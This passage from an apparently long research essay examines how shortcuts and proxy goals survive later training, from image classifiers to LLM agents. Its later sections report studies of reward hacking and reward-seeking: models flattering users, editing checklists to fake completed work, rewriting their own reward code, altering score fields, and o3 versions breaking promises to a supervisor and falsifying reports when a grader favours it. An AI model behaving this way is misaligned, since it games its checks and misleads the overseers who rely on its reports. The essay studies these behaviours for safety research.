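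With low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed connected to the original and kept responding to the box. With a high learning rate, the loss rose between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer responded to the box. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links high learning rates to robustness against misleading cues. But Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps are likely to distort useful features from the first stage too, in which case one might as well train from scratch.

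The mechanism also changed when the box had perfectly predicted the label in the first stage. The network had then learned nothing about the photographs, so it had to learn to classify them from scratch once the boxes were gone. A partly reliable shortcut can therefore be harder to remove than a perfect one, because the network has also learned enough about the real task to perform adequately on the new data without changing its response to the shortcut.

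The paper's remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, pushes the network away from its old solution. While the network trains on the clean images, an extra term in the loss encourages a barrier, a region of high loss, on the straight line between the new weights and the original ones. Another term makes the network's internal representation of each class similar with and without the box. The table shows that this worked almost perfectly with ten classes but less well with a hundred, where networks that had originally seen boxes on 90 per cent of their images still followed the box 46 per cent of the time when the photograph changed. The method also needs some images with the cue, so the designer must already know what the shortcut is.

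### Overwriting bias with a different mix of images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They first trained one network to tell men from women, as an extreme case of a network with gendered features, and trained others to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all of them on 1,024 images to detect each of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. The gendered network was no more biased than the others on seven of the attributes. It was more biased on the other four, most of all on bags under the eyes, where the difference disappeared only when the researchers used around 4,096 images.

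Inherited bias was more likely to survive when gender was easier to see than the new attribute, and when the attribute was also correlated with gender in the new dataset. Both findings make sense if the network uses the easiest cue that works.

Changing the mix of fine-tuning images reduced bias. In one test, only 20 per cent of the people with eye bags were women. A network given general visual training and then fine-tuned on 1,024 images with the same proportion often labelled men without eye bags as having them. Its false positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising the proportion of women among people with eye bags to 30 per cent in the fine-tuning images cut the gap to 27 points without any loss in a standard measure of performance. At 40 per cent, the gap was 5 points and the measure fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85 (where 1 is perfect). Reweighting existing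 images instead of collecting new ones cut the gap from 45 to 17 points at the 40 per cent level.

These modest changes produced large improvements, but it is not clear how much of the original gap came from the first stage. The fine-tuning images with 20 per cent women were themselves heavily biased, so much of the improvement may have come from removing a correlation that the model would otherwise have learned in the second stage. The comparison with the gendered network is better evidence about inherited bias, and the remedy in that case was simply more data.

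### What may explain the disagreement

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their results and those of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. They retrained their whole network, while many of the earlier experiments retrained only the last layer. This explanation fits the yellow square, whose effect disappeared only with full retraining, but not the association between men and old age, which survived full retraining on balanced faces, or the boxes, which still controlled a network after full retraining.

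*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread across a network's layers. Earlier layers mostly encode the misleading cue and later ones mostly lose the useful features, in proportions that vary with the dataset and the type of network. A remedy that freezes some layers and retrains others may therefore work in one case and fail in another.

The contents of the second dataset seem more important. On the images without boxes, relying on boxes caused no errors, so training did not discourage it. Relying on the cue did cause errors when yellow squares were scattered over all classes, and when both men and women appeared with and without eye bags. The cue therefore has to be present and misleading in the second stage, and leaving it out is not enough. Distinguishing these two kinds of "unbiased" data resolves most of the apparent conflict.

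The balanced faces remain an exception. One possible reason is that the network had learned to tell old from young in the first stage, so it already had a biased rule that worked fairly well when the second stage began. The networks that learned about eye bags had no such rule. The two papers also used different standards. Salman and colleagues looked for any excess reliance on gender compared with a network that had an unbiased start, while Wang and Russakovsky mostly asked how far a gap in error rates could shrink. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate among values up to 0.1, while the age experiment used only 0.05. None of these experiments varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell which one matters.

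### Bringing a corrected shortcut back

All the measures so far are based on a network's answers. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, ask whether a shortcut that no longer affects the answers remains in a usable form. One of their datasets links blond hair with women, and another shows small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors.

Their test works on the list of numbers that a network computes just before its last layer. For the dogs, it goes as follows:

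1. Among the small dogs, find the average difference between the lists for indoor and outdoor pictures, after partly removing whatever separates small dogs from big ones. This difference is a direction that represents the background. Do the same for the big dogs.
2. Discard the direction if it doesn't separate the two backgrounds clearly or if there are too few pictures to estimate it.
3. For each test picture, measure how far its list deviates from the class average along this direction, and triple the deviation.
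4. Pass the altered list to the network's original last layer and see what it answers.

The test only amplifies what the network has already computed for that picture, so it adds no new information about the background. If the last layer has stopped using the background, its answers should hardly change.

Lu and Ji measure accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as small dogs outdoors. The table gives this accuracy in per cent and the number of percentage points it lost under the test, averaged over five runs. The method in the third row retrains only the last layer to reduce the bias. The method in the fourth row suppresses the link between label and cue by adapting NegGrad+, which was designed to make networks forget particular training data.

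| Training | Hair: accuracy | Hair: points lost | Dogs: accuracy | Dogs: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 36.7 | 22.8 | 33.4 | 31.4 |
| Balanced groups from the start | 80.6 | 2.7 | 77.4 | 2.2 |
| Retrained last layer | 81.7 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 11.4 |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 81.8 | 35.7 | 70.6 | 36.2 |

On the hair dataset, the last three networks are almost equally accurate, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Under the test, the network with balanced training barely changes, but the adapted NegGrad+ network loses nearly half its accuracy in the worst group. Random directions lower accuracy by less than a point on average, so the damage doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

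The balanced network was trained on balanced groups, starting from the same general-purpose weights as the biased network rather than from the biased network itself. Its good result shows the benefit of never learning the shortcut, but is little evidence of how well later training can remove it. Balanced training also works less well when the rare groups are small. On a third dataset, with land and water birds, it reached only 50.3 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 81.3 per cent for retraining the last layer.

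Lu and Ji also trained simple classifiers to read the cue from the networks' internal numbers. These classifiers worked about as well on the corrected networks as on the biased ones. This alone is no cause for concern, since a network can encode a picture's background without using it to identify the dog. The networks differ in whether the last layer still responds to that information. When Lu and Ji retrained the last layer of the NegGrad+ dog network on both normal and amplified lists, its loss under the test fell from 36.2 to 4.4 points, although the background information was still there. The same retraining lowered the hair network's ordinary accuracy in the worst group from 81.8 to 50.6 per cent.

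The size of these effects depends on the test's settings. On the hair dataset, the corrected networks lost an average of 32.2 points when the test tripled the deviation, 4.2 points when it increased the deviation by a quarter, and 1.9 points when the researchers fully removed the direction that separates the classes. A large loss shows that a strong intervention can revive the shortcut, but real pictures may never produce so large a deviation. A network that passes the test could still contain a shortcut that a different kind of intervention would revive.

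The test therefore leaves Wang and Russakovsky's conclusion partly open. They showed that a different mix of images can correct a network's answers, but they did not check whether the network still contained a suppressed shortcut. Such a shortcut may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers on similar images. It matters more if training will continue, because if the last layer still responds to the old cue, a little more training may be enough to make the network use it again.

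### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The need for misleading cues in the second stage applies most directly to the maze. The corner is always there, so moving the cheese is like putting the box in a random place rather than leaving it out. The experiments on balanced data are therefore a better guide to the mouse than those on data without the cue. They suggest that moving the cheese will weaken the preference for the corner but may not eliminate it. An obstacle course where the corner never comes into view would be more like fine-tuning without boxes, and a preference for corners could easily survive it.

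ConCon also has a direct counterpart in the mouse and cheese example. Suppose the cheese is always in the top right corner in the first stage, always beside a lamp in the second and always on a red tile in the third. A mouse that trains on these stages in turn could learn three proxies and never learn to look for cheese. If lamps and red tiles also appear away from the cheese in every stage, mixing the stages should teach the mouse that only the cheese matters. Otherwise, even in the mixture, going to whichever of the three cues is present would work as well as looking for cheese.

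The amount of data a classifier needs does not carry over to an agent, because an agent has to try the right action before it can learn from it. If 10 per cent of mazes have moved cheese and the mouse heads for the cheese in 1 per cent of those, only one episode in a thousand teaches it that reaching the cheese there is rewarded, whereas a classifier would learn from one image in ten. A designer therefore can't use the 10-point shift that nearly halved the gap for eye bags to decide how many mazes to change.

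Keeping old data also means something different for a reinforcement learning agent than for an image classifier. Busch and colleagues could add all the old images to each new task. A designer can keep the old mazes, but an agent trained with PPO that returns to one learns only from what its current policy does there. A replay buffer comes closer to keeping the old data, but it contains only what the agent has already done.

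Balancing an agent's training levels also doesn't guarantee that its experience will be balanced, because the data it sees depends on what it has learned to do. In the balanced face dataset, gender and age stay unrelated whatever the network learns, but in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's own routine made its location predictive of the signal.

Reinforcement learning can nevertheless remove an agent's reliance on misleading cues when its behaviour doesn't affect what it sees. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) used it to train a model to rate the quality of images. Before this training, two irrelevant cues in the input shifted the model's ratings. When the researchers assigned the cues independently of image quality, training reduced both shifts to less than 0.01. When the cues were correlated with quality, the shifts grew to more than 1.3, and the resulting model did worse than the one trained with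 independent cues once the researchers reversed the correlation. In both cases, the model's ratings had no effect on which images it saw next, so relying on the cues could not stop it from seeing images that contradicted them.

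## Language-model agents trained in stages

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a move in a game or a command to a computer. Its developers first train a network on a large body of text and then use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. This variety should weaken a proxy that fails in some tasks, as going to the corner fails once the cheese moves. But some strategies earn reward in every task, such as aiming for whatever will be rewarded by the grader, the program that scores the work. Varied tasks in the later stage could therefore remove narrow proxies and leave broad ones in place, or even favour them.

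### A Pac-Man curriculum

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, used a seven-stage curriculum to teach Pac-Man to an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that processes images and text. In the main experiment, the agent received the maze as text and answered with up, down, left or right. It had to collect every ordinary pellet before it lost all its lives to the ghosts. A typical first-stage maze was 7 by 7 cells, with one ghost and 9 pellets. Last-stage mazes were 15 by 15, with four ghosts and 118 pellets.

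Before training, the model cleared none of 96 games at the final level of difficulty. The best trained version cleared 78 of 96, or 81 per cent, on eight held-out layouts. Wang and colleagues also used those layouts to pick the best version, so the figure probably overstates its performance slightly. An earlier version cleared 77 games, but a version from between those two cleared only 61.

Training on the hardest mazes also improved play in easier ones. Once the final stage began, the agent no longer practiced directly on stages four and five, but its clears out of 96 attempts rose from 91 to 96 on stage four and from 83 to 96 on stage five. Wang and colleagues say it would take matched comparisons to separate the effect of the curriculum from the effects of the other training choices.

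### Practice close to the end of the game

In the final stage, many training games started from positions saved shortly before the agent had lost a life. In one batch that Wang and colleagues examined from a separate training run, the agent won all 192 games. Of these, 132 were restarts from eleven saved positions in two final-stage mazes. At most 15 pellets were left in 96 of the restarts, and 48 of those had only one.

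A rough calculation shows how much a shorter task can raise the success rate. Suppose the agent has the same small chance of losing the game for each remaining pellet. If it clears 81 per cent of games with 118 pellets, it will clear about 97 per cent with 15 left and 99.8 per cent with one left. The real restarts were probably harder than this assumes, since they came just before a death. Still, an agent can win nearly every restart and lose a fifth of its full games without having learned anything wrong.

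This looks like narrow practice rather than a proxy goal. An agent that collects the last pellet has the same goal as one that collects all 118, and restarting a game changes where play begins but not which moves are right. The agent could still have learned a shortcut that works better near the end of a game, such as running straight for the nearest pellet without keeping an escape route open. A clear rate can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't record how the agent lost.

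The agent's training score would mislead its designer. A rule that moves the agent up a stage when it wins most of its training games would have promoted this agent with a perfect score. On the next level of difficulty, with larger mazes, a different structure and 192 pellets, two versions of the agent each cleared 0 of 96 games. This is more likely a capability failure than a misgeneralized goal, although the score alone isn't enough to be sure.

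Wang and colleagues found that training on mazes of several sizes helped the model learn to read screenshots. It transcribed 76 per cent of the test screenshots without an error, compared with 48 per cent after training on a single size. They trained the visual part of the model first and kept the language part fixed, to make the model less likely to memorise the training layouts and ignore the image.

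### Tricks that spread from task to task

The Pac-Man agent earned reward only for playing well, whereas *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) deliberately built a curriculum of tasks that a language model could exploit. An early task rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's political views. A later one let it edit a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

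Training on the early tasks made the model more likely to exploit the later ones. After the full curriculum, it occasionally rewrote the code that calculated its own reward, which no stage had trained it to do. Retraining the model not to exploit the early tasks made this rewriting rarer but did not eliminate it.

Flattering a user and editing a checklist have little in common on the surface, so the model had presumably learned something broader than either trick. The retraining penalized that broader tendency only in the tasks it covered. The model was like the classifiers that gave the right answers after fine-tuning but still responded to the old cue elsewhere. Unlike the reward in the cheese grid, however, the reward in these stages favoured behaviour that the designers did not want.

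*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar results in four test environments. The models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence in an answer or altering a score field they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

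Prakash and Buvanesh's language model learned a full search once its training included graphs of intermediate difficulty, on which its shortcut often failed. Training on later tasks does not correct a shortcut in this way if the shortcut earns full reward on them.

### A proxy that no task penalizes

A model that has read about how developers train AI systems could learn to aim for the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also earn high reward without doing this.

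Later mazes can penalize going to the corner, but no level distinguishes pursuing reward itself from pursuing the intended goal, because an agent that pursues reward optimally earns as much as possible in every level. Its regret is always zero, so selecting levels by regret cannot expose the difference.

A reward-seeking model can lose reward because it is wrong about the grader. Training may then correct its beliefs about the grader without changing its goal. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about safety training, which might teach a model only which behaviour earns reward in certain settings. They conclude that adding more varied tasks, the standard remedy for a proxy goal, may fail in this case.

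Reward-seeking also comes in several forms that training may not separate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one kind of model that aims for reward over the whole episode and another that aims for the return credited to a single action. It treats reward-seekers as one type in a broader category.

### Testing successive versions of o3

Since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically in training, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed. For one comparison, they generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.

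Let R(grader f, users not-f) be how often the first copy uses style f, and R(grader not-f, users f) how often the second copy does. The measure is the difference:

R(grader f, users not-f) − R(grader not-f, users f)

If the first copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the model sides with the grader by 50 percentage points. For the style comparisons, the researchers mostly used differences in log-odds, which are easier to compare when a style is already very common or very rare.

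The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants. In early trials, each set of documents described only one party's wishes, and the model assumed that the other parties wanted the same. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style.

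To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, because the original model already favoured the grader.

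They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points of one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair. One of the four parties, a fictional European law, was a control.

On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller in the other two, where it was also uncertain for some pairs of parties. Højmark and colleagues do not know why the sets differed, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in the tasks with the smaller rise.

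The largest effect was on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after training on each set of documents.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
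|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often after seeing documents that described a grader rewarding task completion as it had before seeing any documents. The opposite documents made it mostly honest, even though they described a leadership that wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced the same pattern.

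The larger shifts do not seem to come simply from a later version being better at absorbing the documents, because that should also have enlarged the shifts in conflicts between users and leadership, and it mostly did not. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations and found none sufficient.

Even so, the experiment follows a single run, and nobody varied the mix or order of its tasks. It shows that reward-seeking grew with more training, but not whether variety caused the growth. The kind of training clearly matters. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shifts were 15 points with this training and 2 without it.

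### How training selects traits

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any measurable tendency, such as mentioning the grader. Apollo Research reports testing the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models.

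The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, shows how one can calculate a pressure of this kind. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let s(y) be 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 otherwise. Suppose a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by w(y), where the average of w is 1. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

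Σ π(y) w(y) s(y) − Σ π(y) s(y) = Cov(w, s)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. For example, suppose 20 per cent of answers mention the grader. These succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, so the average success rate is 44 per cent. If training multiplies each probability in proportion to success, the factors are 60/44 and 40/44, and the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 20 to 27 per cent.

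Training can make a trait more common even if the reward function does not include it. One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* used a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. As expected, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. Going to the corner becomes more common in the same way while the cheese is in the corner.

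### Why variety could favour broad strategies

The calculation so far treats training as one pool of answers. To see the effect of variety, suppose training is split equally among N environments. In each one, the model can earn full reward with either a trick that works only there or a general strategy that works in all of them, and anything else earns nothing.

In the earlier model of correction, a strategy that the agent rarely tries takes a time of about 1 divided by its starting probability to become dominant. Let g be the starting probability of the general strategy, and p that of the right trick in each environment. Every training episode can strengthen the general strategy, so it needs a time of about 1/g. Each trick benefits from only one episode in N, so it needs about N/p. The general strategy therefore wins if

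N > p/g

Suppose the model starts by using each environment's trick once in 100 attempts and the general strategy once in 10,000. Learning the general strategy takes about 10,000 units of training, however many environments there are. With 10 environments, learning the tricks takes only about 1,000 units, so the model learns them first. With 1,000 environments, the tricks would take about 100,000 units, so the model learns the general strategy first. In this example, adding environments slows down the learning of the tricks, because each one gets less practice, but doesn't speed up the learning of the general strategy.

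The amount of computation also matters. If training on the 1,000 environments stops after 5,000 units, the model has learned neither. *Trait Hitchhiking* also tests the Price equation on small language models, but tracking traits accurately does not establish that reward-seeking will prevail in a particular training run.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier and separate toy model, reaches a similar result. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line on a log-log plot, and the condition N = p/g also gives a straight line there. *Physics of RL* presents the link between diversity and reward-seeking as a hypothesis.

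The o3 results fit this hypothesis but do not test it. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same total computation for each, and measure how strongly each copy favors what its grader rewards over the intended task.

### Broad strategies that designers want

This argument depends on how well a strategy transfers between environments, and reward-seeking is not the only one that transfers. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well. Reading the instructions carefully or doing what the user asked would help in most environments too. Training on varied environments therefore favours these over narrow tricks, just as it favours reward-seeking.

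If "do what the user asked" and "do what the grader rewards" are general strategies that earn the same reward in every environment, adding environments favours neither, and the one the model tries more often at the start becomes dominant first. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics of this kind, in which the state of the model before reinforcement learning affects what it learns. Teaching the intended behaviour before reinforcement learning might therefore help more than adding environments afterwards. A faulty grader would work against this, because reward-seeking would then earn reward in some tasks where the intended behaviour earns none.

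There is some evidence that intended traits can also spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas they weren't trained on, and the gains persisted despite attempts to undermine them. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on these benchmarks if it recognised what they were scoring. One could test for this by giving the trained models documents that describe a grader with different preferences and checking whether the beneficial behaviour remains.
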